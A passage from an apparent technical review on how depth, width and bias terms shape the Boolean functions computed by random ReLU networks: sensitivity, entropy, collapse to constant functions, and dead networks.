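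### Other kinds of perturbation

Whether a network counts as insensitive depends on which input changes are allowed. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, allowed every input coordinate to change by any amount. They proved that in networks of constant depth, a small step along the gradient, the direction in which the output changes fastest, almost always flips the sign of the output. The length of the step is of order 1/√n times the length of the input vector.

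This is compatible with the bound of De Palma and colleagues. A gradient step changes every coordinate slightly, while a bit flip moves one coordinate from −1 to 1. Thirteen flips in 10,000 bits move the input by 7 percent of its norm, while a gradient step moves it by on the order of 1 percent. Bartlett and colleagues explain their result by showing that these networks are close to linear around a typical input. That fits the table's results for longer inputs, where ten layers barely change the behavior of a threshold unit.

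They also proved that when depth grows as a suitable power of the input dimension, the function is essentially constant, so such small perturbations no longer exist. They left open how sensitivity declines between these two extremes. The angle rule answers this question for random single-bit flips in very wide networks, but not for perturbations chosen to change the output.

Wide random spiking networks also tolerate many flips. Their units add up input over time and fire when the total crosses a threshold. In *Random Spiking Neural Networks Are Stable and Spectrally Simple*, Araya, Datres and Kutyniok (2025) proved that the output of such a network most likely stays the same when as many as order √n input bits change. They also remark that composing Boolean functions usually increases sensitivity as depth grows. In random ReLU networks, greater depth reduces sensitivity.

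### Why other measures can show more complexity

Some studies of random networks measure complexity by frequency instead of by bit flips, and their results can look inconsistent with a steady decline in sensitivity. If input bits are written as −1 and 1, any function on the Boolean cube is a weighted sum of products of those bits. The frequency of a product, also called its degree, is the number of bits in it. The degree-0 term is constant, degree-1 terms are linear, and the parity of all n bits has degree n.

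Yang and Salman (2019), in *A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks*, calculated how much each degree contributes to the variance of a wide random network's final sum. For 128-bit inputs and depths from 1 to 128, they found that adding layers raises the share of the higher degrees up to an optimal depth and then lowers it. The optimal depth is larger for higher degrees. They summarize this by saying that deeper networks learn more complex features.

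The angle between neighbors explains how this fits with falling sensitivity. If each degree is weighted by its share of the variance, the mean degree is n(1 − cos θ_L)/2. This is the counterpart of average sensitivity for the sum before thresholding, and every ReLU layer lowers it. For seven bits without bias terms:

| Hidden layers L | Share of the constant part | Mean degree, constant part included | Mean degree of the remaining part |
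|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 51% | 0.71 | 1.5 |
| 32 | 97.5% | 0.07 | 2.9 |

Without hidden layers, the final sum is linear. ReLU layers move most of its variance into the constant part and spread the rest over higher degrees. As the inputs become equally far apart, the non-constant part gets closer to independent noise on each string, which has a mean degree of about 3.5. In deeper networks, the final sum therefore varies less from input to input, but more irregularly.

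A measure that leaves out a function's constant part misses the main effect of depth. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) evaluated random networks with two real-valued inputs on a 64 × 64 grid and computed the average frequency of the resulting picture. By this measure, ReLU networks had low complexity at every depth and weight size tested, with almost no variation between draws. In networks with tanh, Gaussian or sine units, complexity rose sharply with depth and weight size.

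The study's main text defines the frequency average as starting at the first nonzero frequency, so an almost uniformly gray picture can score the same as one with strong contrast. Neighboring points on the grid are also much closer together than neighboring seven-bit strings. The study is good evidence that ReLU networks keep producing smooth functions on such a grid as layers are added, but it does not measure how often flipping a bit changes an output or how close the functions are to constant.

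## How probability gathers on the two constant functions

The average sensitivity of random ReLU networks falls toward zero with depth. This could happen because every network becomes a little less sensitive or because a growing share of them compute a constant function. The distribution of the ones count T distinguishes the two explanations. For seven-bit inputs, most of the decline comes from networks that have become constant.

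### Before any hidden layers

A random threshold unit without a bias term is equally likely to have any T from 0 to 127 on {0,1}^7. Mingard and colleagues proved this by drawing the absolute values of the weights first and then their signs.

Suppose the absolute values of the weights are fixed and A is the set of negative weights. Rearranging shows that T equals the number of sets of weights whose absolute values add up to more than those in A. So T is the rank of A's total among the totals of all 128 sets. The totals are all different, and each set is equally likely to be A, so each rank is equally likely too. This holds for any weight distribution in which each weight is as likely to be negative as positive, whatever its size and whatever the other signs.

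A uniform distribution over T already heavily favors unbalanced functions. The constant function 0 is the only one with T = 0, so it has probability 1/128, compared with 2^−128 if all functions were equally likely. A threshold unit can compute only seven functions with T = 1, and these share another 1/128. The functions with T = 64 also share 1/128, but there are far more of them. The class-balance entropy averages about 0.72 bits, compared with 0.99 for uniformly random functions.

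If the hidden units pass on their weighted sums unchanged, the layers multiply out to a single set of weights with the same symmetry. Mingard and colleagues showed that T then has the same distribution at every depth and width, so any change from this starting point must come from the ReLU.

### Why expected entropy falls with each ReLU layer

Mingard and colleagues' main theorem on depth is that adding a ReLU layer lowers the expected class-balance entropy. It covers any finite set of inputs and assumes Gaussian weights and infinitely wide hidden layers. The entropy strictly decreases in networks without bias terms unless all the inputs are perfectly correlated. The theorem needs further conditions if the network has bias terms.

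The proof begins with the angle rule, under which a ReLU layer raises the correlation between any two inputs' final sums unless they are already perfectly correlated.

Higher correlations make the sums more likely to both be positive. For two inputs at angle θ, a random threshold unit outputs 1 on both with probability 1/2 − θ/(2π). This probability is 25 percent for orthogonal inputs. Ten ReLU layers reduce their angle to 29 degrees, which raises the probability to 42 percent.

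No such simple formula exists in general for three or more inputs, but Slepian's inequality gives the direction of the change. If the correlations in a set of mean-zero Gaussian numbers rise while the variances stay fixed, the probability that all the numbers are positive rises too. Mingard and colleagues prove a version of this by moving from the old correlations to the new ones in many small steps, changing one correlation at a time. With every other number held fixed, the remaining two follow a two-dimensional Gaussian distribution. Stretching the plane until this distribution is round turns the region where both numbers are positive into a wedge. A higher correlation makes the wedge wider, so it contains more probability.

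These probabilities determine the moments of T, which are the averages of its powers. T is a sum of 128 outputs that are each 0 or 1, so the average of T² is the sum, over all pairs of inputs, of the probability that both give a 1. The average of T³ is the same kind of sum over triples, and higher powers follow the same pattern. Every moment from the second onward therefore rises with depth. The average of T stays the same, because each output is 1 half the time at any depth.

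The last step connects the moments to the entropy. Reversing the signs of the output unit's weights swaps ones and zeros, so p = T/2^n and 1 − p have the same distribution. The two terms of the entropy are then equal on average, and a power series gives

expected H = (2/ln 2) · [1/2 − Σ ⟨p^k⟩ / (k(k − 1))]

where the sum runs over k = 2, 3, 4, … and ⟨p^k⟩ is the average of p^k over random networks. Every moment appears with a minus sign, so the entropy falls as the moments rise. If the prior is split evenly between the two constant functions, each moment is 1/2, the sum is also 1/2, and the expected entropy is zero.

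As printed, this last lemma omits the minus sign in the definition of entropy and so states that the entropy increases. With the sign restored, the lemma gives the theorem. In the {0,1} coding, the swap of ones and zeros applies to all inputs except the all-zero string, whose output is always 0.

The theorem shows that expected entropy falls with each layer, but not how fast or how far. The expected entropy could level off well above zero, or take thousands of layers to get close to zero.

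### How the distribution of T changes shape

Mingard and colleagues also sampled finite networks with seven inputs and up to eight hidden layers of 64 units, drawing the weights with σ_w = 1. With inputs in {0,1}^7 and no bias terms, the flat distribution of T became U-shaped as depth increased, though its middle stayed relatively flat even at eight layers. The probability of T = 0 rose with depth toward its limit of 1/2. A larger bias scale had a similar effect.

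In the {−1,1} coding, where a threshold unit without bias terms always has T = 64, the expected entropy starts at 1 and can only fall. In the samples, the spike at 64 spread out within a few layers. Mingard and colleagues regard the spike as a special case caused by the symmetry of this one model. None of the other ReLU networks and threshold units they tested was an exception to the preference for unbalanced functions.

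A simplified model explains both sequences. Suppose every pair of inputs has the same correlation ρ. The final sum for input i, scaled to variance 1, can then be written as

√ρ · g + √(1 − ρ) · εᵢ

where g is one Gaussian number shared by all inputs and the εᵢ are independent Gaussian numbers, one for each input. For a given g, each output is 1 with probability Φ(g√(ρ/(1 − ρ))), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal number is below x. At ρ = 1/2 the square root equals 1 and this probability is Φ(g), which is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so T is uniform. Below 1/2 the distribution has a hump in the middle, and above 1/2 it is U-shaped.

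Two typical strings in {0,1}^7 have a correlation of about 1/2, which is consistent with the flat distribution for threshold units, and every ReLU layer raises it. Typical strings in {−1,1}^7 are close to orthogonal, and their correlation reaches about 1/2 only after two layers. The distribution of T should therefore have a hump after one layer, be nearly flat after two and be U-shaped from the third layer on.

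The same split into a shared part and an individual part appears in work on ordinary classifiers. *Initial Guessing Bias* (Francazi, Lucchi and Baity-Jesi, 2023) analyzes wide untrained networks with zero bias terms on random Gaussian inputs. For a fixed draw of the weights, an output unit's value varies across inputs around a center, and that center varies from draw to draw. If the centers of two output units are far apart compared with the spread across inputs, the network assigns most inputs to one class.

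Francazi and colleagues also tested small untrained convolutional networks, which are designed for images, on photographs of cats and dogs. With ReLU units and max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each patch, most networks put nearly all the photographs in one class. With tanh units and average pooling, the split was most often close to even. They found that depth strengthens an existing imbalance but does not create one. This agrees with the angle rule, in which the positive average of the ReLU outputs supplies the shared part and further layers enlarge it.

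Mingard and colleagues ran a similar test on images. They drew the weights of a four-layer convolutional ReLU network 100,000 times and ran it on 100 images of handwritten digits or everyday objects. Unbalanced classifications were again common, so the effect is not limited to bit strings, although these experiments do not measure how it grows over many layers.

### How widely the prior spreads

Many functions share each intermediate value of T, and the prior could concentrate on a few of them or spread over all of them. Mozeika and colleagues measured this spread with the entropy of the full prior over functions, −Σ P(f) log₂ P(f). This entropy is zero if every network computes the same function and 2^n bits if all functions are equally likely.

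The entropy calculation uses the Gaussian description of infinitely wide networks. Each unit of the lowest layer copies one randomly chosen entry of the input, which includes an extra entry that always equals 1. At depth zero the network can therefore only copy a bit or output a constant. The entropy first rises as the layers above combine these copies into new functions. With further depth, it falls for ReLU units and continues to rise for sign units.

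In the infinite-depth limit, ReLU networks have one bit of entropy because they are evenly split between the two constant functions. Mozeika and colleagues plot entropy divided by 2^n, so this bit is hard to distinguish from zero for larger n. Networks of sign units approach the opposite extreme, where all 2^(2^n) functions are equally likely. Without the constant entry, sign networks have the same limit as chaotic tanh networks without bias terms.

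Boolean circuits behave in much the same way. Random circuits of AND gates converge to a single function. By contrast, circuits of three-input majority gates, which output 1 for half of their possible inputs, approach the uniform distribution over Boolean functions if the available inputs include the bits, their negations and both constants. In these examples, as with ReLU and sign units, the collapse occurs when the units are biased toward one output value.

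The limits are derived analytically, but the evidence for the steady fall and rise in between comes from calculations for small n. Mozeika and colleagues computed the entropy exactly for two input bits and estimated it for more bits by sampling from the Gaussian distribution. They conjecture that the trend is monotonic after the initial rise, but only the decline in expected class-balance entropy has been proved.

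### What share of networks is not constant

Neither result establishes how many layers it takes for constant functions to dominate. The angle rule provides an estimate for infinitely wide networks without bias terms.

After many layers, all pairs of inputs are at nearly the same angle θ_L ≈ 3π/L, so the model with one shared Gaussian number and independent noise becomes accurate. Mozeika and colleagues use the same equal-correlation form to derive their infinite-depth limit. Since 1 − ρ ≈ θ_L²/2, the noise has standard deviation

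√(1 − ρ) ≈ θ_L/√2 ≈ 3π/(√2 L)

The function is constant if all 2^n final sums have the same sign. The noise spreads the sums over an interval whose expected length is 3π/(√2 L) times R, where R is the expected range, largest minus smallest, of 2^n independent standard normal numbers. The shared number shifts this whole interval up or down. The function is not constant exactly when zero lies inside the interval. The interval is short in a deep network, and the shared number has a probability density of 1/√(2π) near zero, so

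P(not constant) ≈ (1/√(2π)) · (3π/(√2 L)) · R = (3√π / 2L) · R

For n = 7 there are 128 numbers with an expected range of about 5.2, which gives a probability of about 14/L. This formula applies only when L is well above 14. At smaller depths, the approximation can use the actual angles and the full Gaussian distribution of the shared number. The results for inputs in {−1,1}^7 are:

| Hidden layers L | Networks that are not constant | Average sensitivity, all networks | Average sensitivity, non-constant networks |
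|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.73 | 1.7 |
| 8 | about 70% | 0.99 | 1.4 |
| 16 | about 50% | 0.70 | 1.4 |
| 32 | 32% | 0.45 | 1.4 |
| 64 | 18% | 0.26 | 1.4 |
| 128 | 10% | 0.15 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 1.4% | 0.02 | 1.5 |

The last column shows the average sensitivity of the networks that are not constant. Constant functions have zero sensitivity, so this is the average over all networks divided by the share that is not constant. It hardly changes from 8 to 1,000 layers, while the overall average falls by a factor of almost 50. A very deep random network is usually constant, but the few that aren't are about as sensitive as the non-constant networks with eight layers.

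Dividing 3n/L by the formula for the share of non-constant networks cancels the depth and leaves a limiting value of 2n/(√π R), which is 1.5 for seven bits.

At eight layers, the estimate gives each constant function a probability of roughly 15 percent. The networks that Mingard and colleagues sampled were therefore still far from the limit of 1/2, unless their width of 64 units sped up the collapse considerably.

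For longer inputs, R grows roughly as 2.4√n, so constant functions dominate only when the depth is well above 6√n layers (about 200 layers for 1,000-bit inputs). A typical network has many more than seven input variables and far fewer than hundreds of plain ReLU layers, so the wide-network calculation does not predict that it starts out exactly constant over all possible inputs. It can still give the same output on nearly all the inputs in a dataset, as in the experiments on photographs, because a dataset contains far fewer than 2^n inputs.

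The estimate also shows why the entropy of the function prior falls slowly. For seven input bits, identifying a non-constant function takes about 67 bits on average in the deep limit. At 1,000 layers, the prior still has about 2 bits of entropy, almost half of it from the 1.4 percent of networks that are not constant.

### The remaining functions have little structure

The remaining functions have an average sensitivity of 1.5, less than half that of a uniformly random function. In the deep limit, this low sensitivity comes only from the imbalance between ones and zeros, not from a tendency to treat similar inputs alike.

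In the model of shared and independent noise, the chance that the function has exactly T ones is proportional to the expected gap between the T-th and (T+1)-th largest of the 128 noise terms. These gaps are wide at the ends and narrow in the middle, so T = 1 is about 18 times as likely as T = 64. In about 13 percent of the non-constant functions, a single input has a different output from all the others. In half of the non-constant functions, the less common output occurs on at most about 12 of the 128 inputs.

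The noise is independent of the input, so the inputs in the smaller class are scattered at random over the cube. The AND of three bits is 1 on 16 inputs that are all close together, and its average sensitivity is 0.75. Placing 16 ones at random instead gives an average sensitivity of about 1.54.

The more a network has equalized the angles between inputs, the more closely it follows the deep limit. A threshold unit on {−1,1}^7 gives different outputs to neighboring strings about half as often as to orthogonal ones. This ratio rises to 79 percent after 10 layers and 96 percent after 100. At moderate depth the non-constant functions still reflect which inputs are similar, but by 100 layers they hardly do.

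This removes a preference that Mingard and colleagues found in shallow networks. Among the functions with T = 64 that a threshold unit computes on {0,1}^7, the seven most common each copy one input bit. At a fixed T, functions with shorter descriptions tended to be more likely. In the deep limit, all functions with the same T become equally likely. Copying a bit is then no more probable than parity or any of the roughly 2.4 × 10^37 other functions with T = 64, which together receive a probability of about 0.05/L.

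The frequency analysis showed the same pattern in the final sum before thresholding. The non-constant part shrinks with depth but becomes more irregular. Depth therefore strengthens the preference for constant functions but weakens the preference for simple functions among the non-constant ones. A single measure such as average sensitivity or expected entropy reflects only the first change. The second affects what a deep network can predict when the data rule out a constant function.

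### A machine made of random gates

In *Exact distribution of the output of a deep-layered machine*, Fink (2026) solved a related model at every depth without taking a limit. The machine has k input bits, k gates in each hidden layer and one output gate. Each gate reads all k bits of the layer below and computes a Boolean function drawn uniformly from all 2^(2^k) possibilities. With only the output gate, every function is equally likely.

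A new layer of gates added just above the inputs sends each of the 2^k input strings to a random string, independently of the others. The existing machine outputs 1 on T strings, so the extended machine outputs 1 on each input with probability T/2^k. The number of inputs on which it outputs 1 is therefore distributed like the number of heads in 2^k tosses of a coin that lands heads with that probability.

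This rule is the Wright–Fisher model from population genetics, which describes how the frequency of a gene variant drifts at random in a population of fixed size. Eventually the variant either disappears or spreads to the whole population. Likewise, T changes at random until it reaches 0 or 2^k, then stays there.

For k = 2, each of the 16 functions starts with a probability of 6.25 percent. Adding one layer raises the probability of each constant function to 16.6 percent and lowers it to 5.3 percent for each function with a single 1 and 4.1 percent for each balanced function. Fink confirmed the predictions for k = 2 by going through every machine with up to five levels of gates, and checked larger machines with samples of two million.

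With added depth, the distribution of T among the non-constant functions spreads out until all values are almost equally likely. The share of non-constant functions shrinks about half as fast, and is eventually multiplied by 1 − 1/2^k at each layer. At about 2^k layers, which Fink calls the crossover depth, T is already spread out but constant functions have only begun to dominate. The preference for unbalanced functions over balanced ones is strongest in absolute terms at this depth, and additional layers mostly turn the remaining functions into constants.

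Fink (2026), in *Deep-layered machines have a built-in Occam's razor*, interprets the spread of T as a preference for simplicity. Fink measures a function's information content by the number of bits needed to state T and then pick out the function among those with that T. Very few functions have a small or large T, so each of them has low information content and a high probability. This measure ignores how the ones are arranged. The function that copies one input bit has the same T as parity, so the two count as equally complex, and the machine produces them equally often at every depth.

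Fink's machine thus collapses to the same two constant functions as a random ReLU network, but for a different reason. Among non-constant functions, only T matters. Fink describes the result as consistent with the limit found by Mozeika and colleagues, while adding the behavior at finite depth.

In Fink's machine, two inputs become indistinguishable when a layer sends them to the same string, and no later layer can separate them. With k gates per layer, this has probability 2^−k in each layer, which falls to zero in the limit of infinite width. Inputs to a sign-unit network can also merge by chance, and this is more likely in narrow layers than in wide ones. ReLU networks collapse even at infinite width, because their units' outputs have a positive average, which brings every pair of inputs closer together in every layer.

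A gate drawn uniformly from all Boolean functions is also as likely to give different outputs to two neighboring strings as to two opposite ones, so the similarity of the inputs has no effect from the start. In a ReLU network, the angle between two inputs affects how often their outputs differ, and this effect fades only gradually. The distributions of T differ too. In Fink's machine, the values of T become almost equally likely, which gives the non-constant functions on seven bits an average sensitivity of about 2.4. In deep ReLU networks, the values near 0 and 128 remain much more likely than those in the middle, and the average is 1.5.

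With seven inputs, constant functions begin to dominate Fink's machine at around 130 layers, while half of all very wide ReLU networks are already constant at about 16. But at great depth, the non-constant share decays exponentially for Fink's machines and only as 1/L for ReLU networks. At 1,000 layers, it is below 0.1 percent for Fink's machines and 1.4 percent for ReLU networks.

The exact solution therefore can't be used to predict the depth at which neural networks collapse. Fink suggests making the model more like a neural network by replacing the arbitrary gates with random threshold functions. The results for sign units indicate that this modified model would collapse at moderate depth only if its layers were narrow or its gates favored one output value.

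## What changes when the layers are narrow

In the infinite-width limit, the angle between two given inputs after a given number of layers is the same in every random network, but at finite width it depends on the weights drawn. A single layer of 64 units typically increases or decreases a small angle by about 18 percent, while an infinitely wide layer would shrink a 10-degree angle by only 2 percent.

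These deviations don't cancel as layers are added, because each layer multiplies the angle it receives. A rise of 20 percent followed by a fall of 20 percent leaves 96 percent of the original angle. The typical angle therefore shrinks faster in narrow networks than in wide ones, and the difference becomes large when the depth is comparable to the width.

### Where the deviations come from

When two representations are nearly parallel, almost every unit in the next layer is active for both inputs or for neither. Suppose m of the N units are active, which is about half. The layer then multiplies the angle between the representations by a ratio of two random lengths. The numerator is the length of a vector of m − 1 independent standard normal numbers, and the denominator is the length of an independent vector of m such numbers.

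The denominator comes from the representation, and the numerator comes from the small difference between the two representations. The numerator has one fewer number because a difference along the representation changes the representation's length but not its direction. In a very wide layer, both lengths are close to √m and the ratio is close to 1, but in a narrow layer they vary. The logarithm of the ratio has a mean of about −1/(2m) and a variance of about 1/m, or about −1/N and 2/N when m = N/2.

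Jakub and Nica derived formulas that also cover larger angles. They tracked ln sin²θ, which for small angles is close to 2 ln θ, because its variance per layer settles at a constant as the angle closes. For small angles and fairly wide layers, the average change per layer is

ln sin²θ_(L+1) ≈ ln sin²θ_L − 2θ_L/(3π) − 2/N

and the variance around this average is about 8/N. The term 2θ_L/(3π) is the infinite-width shrinkage, which fades as the angle closes. The term 2/N stays the same at every depth and takes over once θ_L falls below 3π/N, or 8.4 degrees for 64 units. A wide network reaches that angle after roughly N layers. From then on the typical angle shrinks like exp(−L/N), where the infinite-width rule predicts 1/L.

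With the random deviations left out, the rule has a simple solution for small angles:

1/θ_L ≈ e^(L/N)/θ_0 + (N/(3π)) · (e^(L/N) − 1)

For large N this reduces to the infinite-width formula, 1/θ_0 + L/(3π). If the layers have different widths, the sum of 1/N over the layers replaces L/N, so one layer of 8 units contributes as much as eight layers of 64. The ratio L/N also appears in more general work on random networks. *Dropout Universality* (2026) notes that the first layer's weighted sums are exactly Gaussian at any width, while those of later layers deviate from Gaussian by amounts that can build up with L/N.

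### A check with 5,000 networks

Jakub and Nica drew 5,000 random networks with 256 units per layer and gave each two inputs at an angle of 0.1 radians, or 5.7 degrees. They recorded the mean and standard deviation of ln sin²θ at every layer. Their formulas matched the simulations closely, while the infinite-width rule predicted too little shrinkage in the angle and no variation between networks.

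The formulas give a typical angle of 3.9 degrees after 30 layers, compared with 4.3 degrees in the infinite-width limit. This difference is small compared with the spread across networks. The standard deviation of ln sin²θ has grown to about 0.97, so roughly two thirds of the networks have an angle between 2.4 and 6.4 degrees. About one network in five ends with a larger angle than it started with, which cannot happen in an infinitely wide ReLU network.

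Jakub and Nica also compared the whole predicted distribution with the simulated one. A standard statistical test found no significant difference after 1 layer (p = 0.987) or 30 (p = 0.186). Separately, they used 10,000 random networks of width 1,024 to test the formulas for the mean and variance of a single step, at 100 starting angles from 0.005 to 0.8 radians. The formulas leave out terms of order 1/N², so they are not reliable for layers with only a few units.

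### The typical angle and the mean angle

The average of the ratio of random lengths is exactly 1 whenever at least two units are active. The random deviations therefore lower the typical small angle but leave its mean over many networks unchanged, with a few networks with unusually large angles offsetting the many with small ones. This matches Jakub and Nica's figures, in which ln θ changes by −1/N on average with a variance of 2/N. If ln θ is Gaussian, these changes multiply the mean angle by exp(−1/N + 1/N) = 1.

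The mean still falls because of the infinite-width term, which removes about θ²/(3π) per layer. This term takes most from the networks with the largest angles, so the mean falls faster than in an infinitely wide network, although more slowly than the typical angle. Treating ln θ as a continuous random walk gives the mean in closed form once the starting angle has stopped mattering:

mean θ_L ≈ (3π/L) · e^(−L/(4N)) · ⟨x / sinh x⟩

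where the brackets denote an average over a normal variable x with mean 0 and variance L/(2N). At great depth, the mean's exponential rate of decline is only a quarter of the typical angle's. As shares of the infinite-width angle at the same depth, the two compare as follows:

| Depth | Typical angle | Mean angle |
|---|---|---|
| L = N/8 | 94% | 96% |
| L = N/2 | 77% | 85% |
| L = N | 58% | 72% |
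| L = 2N | 31% | 53% |
| L = 4N | 7% | 29% |

For inputs in {−1,1}^n, the formula nθ_L/π still gives the average sensitivity over many random networks if θ_L is replaced by the mean angle between neighbors, because the chance that two neighbors get different outputs is proportional to the angle between them. When depth is several times the width, much of this mean comes from a few unusual networks, so a small sample will usually miss them and give too low a value.

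### What this means for sampled Boolean functions

Mingard and colleagues sampled networks with up to eight hidden layers of 64 units. For two inputs that start a few degrees apart, the variance of ln sin²θ after eight such layers is 8 × 8/64 = 1. The standard deviation of ln θ is then 0.5, so in about a third of the networks the angle θ differs from its typical value by more than a factor of 1.65.

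Neighboring strings in {−1,1}^7 start 44 degrees apart, where the variance is smaller. Jakub and Nica's full formula gives about 3.6/N per layer at 44 degrees and 6/N at 25 degrees. Over eight layers of 64 units, the variance adds up to about 0.4. For a given pair of neighbors, the angle is then between 17 and 34 degrees in roughly two thirds of the networks. The infinite-width value is 25 degrees.

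This variation has little effect on the sampled averages. The expected average sensitivity at eight layers is about 0.95, compared with 0.99 in the infinite-width limit. With 64 layers of 64 units, it would be about 0.19 instead of 0.26.

Width also has little effect on how many of the eight-layer networks are constant. For small angles, the chance that the output weights produce a non-constant function is roughly proportional to the angles between the representations, so the share of non-constant networks depends mainly on the mean angle. At a width of 64, that share is probably only a few percentage points below the infinite-width estimate of 70 percent. The networks of Valle Pérez and colleagues had two hidden layers of 40 units, which gives an L/N of 1/20 and puts them even closer to the wide limit.

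These estimates are firmer for average sensitivity than for the ones count T. Average sensitivity is a sum over pairs of inputs, and Jakub and Nica's formulas describe one pair at a time, but T depends on all 128 inputs together. *Wide neural networks with general weights* (2026) says that the limit in which depth and width grow together is largely open, and that much less is known about ReLU networks when there is more than one input.

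### Dead networks

Narrow layers can also make a function constant by switching off altogether. Lu, Su and Karniadakis (2018), in *Collapse of deep and narrow neural nets*, calculated how often this happens to a single input. For a given nonzero input, each unit's weighted sum is negative half the time, independently of the other units. A layer of N units therefore outputs zero everywhere with probability 2^(−N). Without bias terms, every later layer then outputs zero too, so the probability that L hidden layers silence the input is

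1 − (1 − 2^(−N))^L

The final sum for a silenced input is exactly zero, so the threshold outputs 0. If the network silences every input, it is dead and computes the constant function 0. Shrinking angles, by contrast, make the two constant functions equally likely in the {−1,1} coding.

If a layer outputs zero for every input, the function is constant even when the network has bias terms. The later layers then process only their own biases, which are the same for all inputs. The constant output can be 0 or 1.

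At any fixed width, the probability that a network is dead goes to 1 as depth grows. Berchenko (2024), in *Simplicity Bias in Overparameterized Machine Learning*, gives an argument for networks without bias terms. The outputs of a ReLU layer are never negative, so a unit in the next layer is off for every input if all N of its weights are negative. All N units meet this condition with probability 2^(−N²). This probability is tiny even at moderate widths, but it is the same in every layer, and adding layers cannot revive a dead network. Lu, Shin and colleagues (2019), in *Dying ReLU and Initialization*, proved the result for networks with bias terms as well, and for any weight distribution that gives each unit at least a fixed chance of having only negative parameters.

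The two probabilities also give bounds on survival. Rister and Rubin (2020), in *Probabilistic bounds on neuron death in deep rectifier networks*, showed that without bias terms a network with L hidden layers of N units is alive with a probability between

(1 − 2^(−N))^L and (1 − 2^(−N²))^(L−1)

The lower bound is the probability that the signal from one particular input stays nonzero through every layer. The upper bound counts as failures only layers that would output zero for every nonnegative input. For ten layers of three units, the bounds allow any probability from 26 to 98 percent.

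In simulations, the probability that a network is dead is closer to the lower bound. Lu and colleagues in 2018 estimated each probability from a million random networks with a single number as input. More than 60 percent of the ten-layer networks were dead at width 3, more than 10 percent at width 5 and about 1 percent at width 10. A sharper bound from their 2019 paper implies that between 90 and 94 percent of such networks are dead when they have ten hidden layers of two units each.

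When a network without bias terms reads a single number, its inputs have only two directions, positive and negative, so the whole network is constant once a layer outputs zero for one input of each sign. The 128 strings of seven bits point in many more directions, and a network reading them will need somewhat more layers to become constant. In the {−1,1} coding, the first layer cannot output zero for every string, because a unit that is off for one string is on for the opposite string.

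Shrinking angles between representations reduce this difference in deeper layers. Once the representations are nearly parallel, a layer that outputs zero for one input will usually output zero for all of them. Rister and Rubin simulated networks with 1 to 15 units per layer and up to 256 layers, using He scaling and 1,024 random inputs. The share of living networks stayed within their bounds and approached the lower bound as depth and width grew. Their general proof of this convergence assumes that the spread of the outputs declines rapidly relative to their mean. In the simulations, the survival rates converged without that rapid decline.

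### How wide a network has to be

Turning the lower bound around gives the width at which a network survives with probability at least p:

N = −log₂(1 − p^(1/L))

In deep networks, the width needed for a given chance of survival grows by one unit each time the depth doubles. A 90 percent chance requires 7 units per layer at 10 layers, 10 units at 100 layers and 14 units at 1,000 layers. Rister and Rubin conclude that a network can grow indefinitely deep without dying if it also grows wider.

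A network needs much more width to keep the angles close to their infinite-width values than it needs to survive, because the deviations depend on L/N, the ratio of depth to width. A network with 1,000 layers of 14 units is likely to survive, but its depth is about 70 times its width, so its representations of different inputs will almost certainly be parallel in practice.

The table shows how many layers it takes before a given input has an even chance of being silenced, which is about 0.69 × 2^N for all but the smallest widths:

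| Width N | Layers for an even chance of silence |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 5.2 |
| 5 | 22 |
| 10 | 710 |
| 64 | 1.3 × 10^19 |

In very wide networks on {−1,1}^7, shrinking angles between inputs make half of the functions constant at about 16 layers. At widths 2 and 3, most networks die well before that depth, meaning that every unit in some layer outputs zero. At width 5 the two effects occur at similar depths, and at width 10 the angles become negligible long before most networks die. For the eight-layer networks of width 64, the chance that some layer outputs only zeros for a given input is about 4 × 10^−19, so dead networks did not affect those samples.

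A layer can make a thresholded function constant without going completely silent. If the same single unit is active for every input, all representations lie along one direction, and every later sum has the same sign for all of them. The network is still alive and its final sum can vary in size, but its output bit is the same for every input. For a given input, a layer leaves exactly one unit active with probability N/2^N, which is N times the probability of silence. That is 38 percent at width 3 and about 1 percent at width 10. In narrow networks, the share of dead networks therefore underestimates the share that compute a constant Boolean function.

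Berchenko attributes the simplicity of wide networks and the constancy of deep, narrow ones to different mechanisms. This is right for dead networks, whose share goes to zero as width grows at fixed depth. But depth also drives very wide ReLU networks toward constant functions, by shrinking the angles between the hidden representations of different inputs.

### Why small outputs do not make a function constant

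Narrow layers also affect the size of the network's output. He scaling keeps the variance of the output constant when averaged over all possible draws of the weights. *The Vanishing Empirical Variance in Randomly Initialized Deep ReLU Networks* (Grzejdziak-Zdziarski, Tax and Loog, 2026) proves that, under this scaling, the kurtosis of the output, a measure of how much the variance depends on rare extreme values, grows without limit as layers of bounded width are added. The variance measured in a finite sample is then almost always close to zero.

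One experiment ran the whole CIFAR-10 training set of small photographs through 10,000 random networks, each with 100 layers of 10 units. After 80 layers, the variance of an output across the photographs was below 0.001 in 90 percent of the networks.

Lengths and output sizes have the same gap between typical and mean behavior as the angles. *Deep ReLU Networks Preserve Expected Length* shows that the mean length of a curve passing through the network shrinks by a factor of exp(−(5/8) · L/N) when all layers have the same width. The typical length and the typical size of the final sum both shrink as exp(−(5/4) · L/N), with twice the exponent. The mean square of the final sum stays constant because a few networks produce very large outputs.

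None of this affects a Boolean function that thresholds the final sum at zero, because only the sign of the sum matters. The variance across inputs can be small because every sum is tiny or because the sums are nearly equal. The function is constant only when the sums are nearly equal and also far from zero relative to their spread.

The same caution applies to another of Berchenko's theorems, which covers other activation functions. It states that if the weights are small enough, the outputs for inputs near zero converge to zero with depth. A network with identity activations satisfies the conditions, yet it computes an ordinary threshold function at every depth.

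A network whose output is nonzero in exact arithmetic can still return 0 for every input on a computer, because computers round extremely small numbers to zero. In standard single precision, this happens below about 10^−45. The final sum typically becomes that small when the depth is about 80 times the width, which is around 800 layers at width 10. The program can avoid this by rescaling the signal along the way.

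## How bias terms and weight scale alter the effect of depth

Without bias terms, the weight scale of a ReLU network has no effect on its Boolean function. For example, Caesar (2026) reports in *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks* that the typical signal in a narrow ReLU network shrinks with depth under He scaling. Raising σ_w² from 2 to about 2.08 prevents this at a width of 64 but does not change the angles between inputs.

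With bias terms, the weight scale does matter. Doubling every weight doubles the input's contribution to the first layer, quadruples its contribution to the second, and so on, while the bias terms keep their size. Keeping the original weights and dividing the bias terms of layer l by 2^l gives the same function. Bias terms therefore become less important with depth when σ_w² is above 2, the value in He scaling, and more important when it is below 2.

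### Variance and covariance with bias terms

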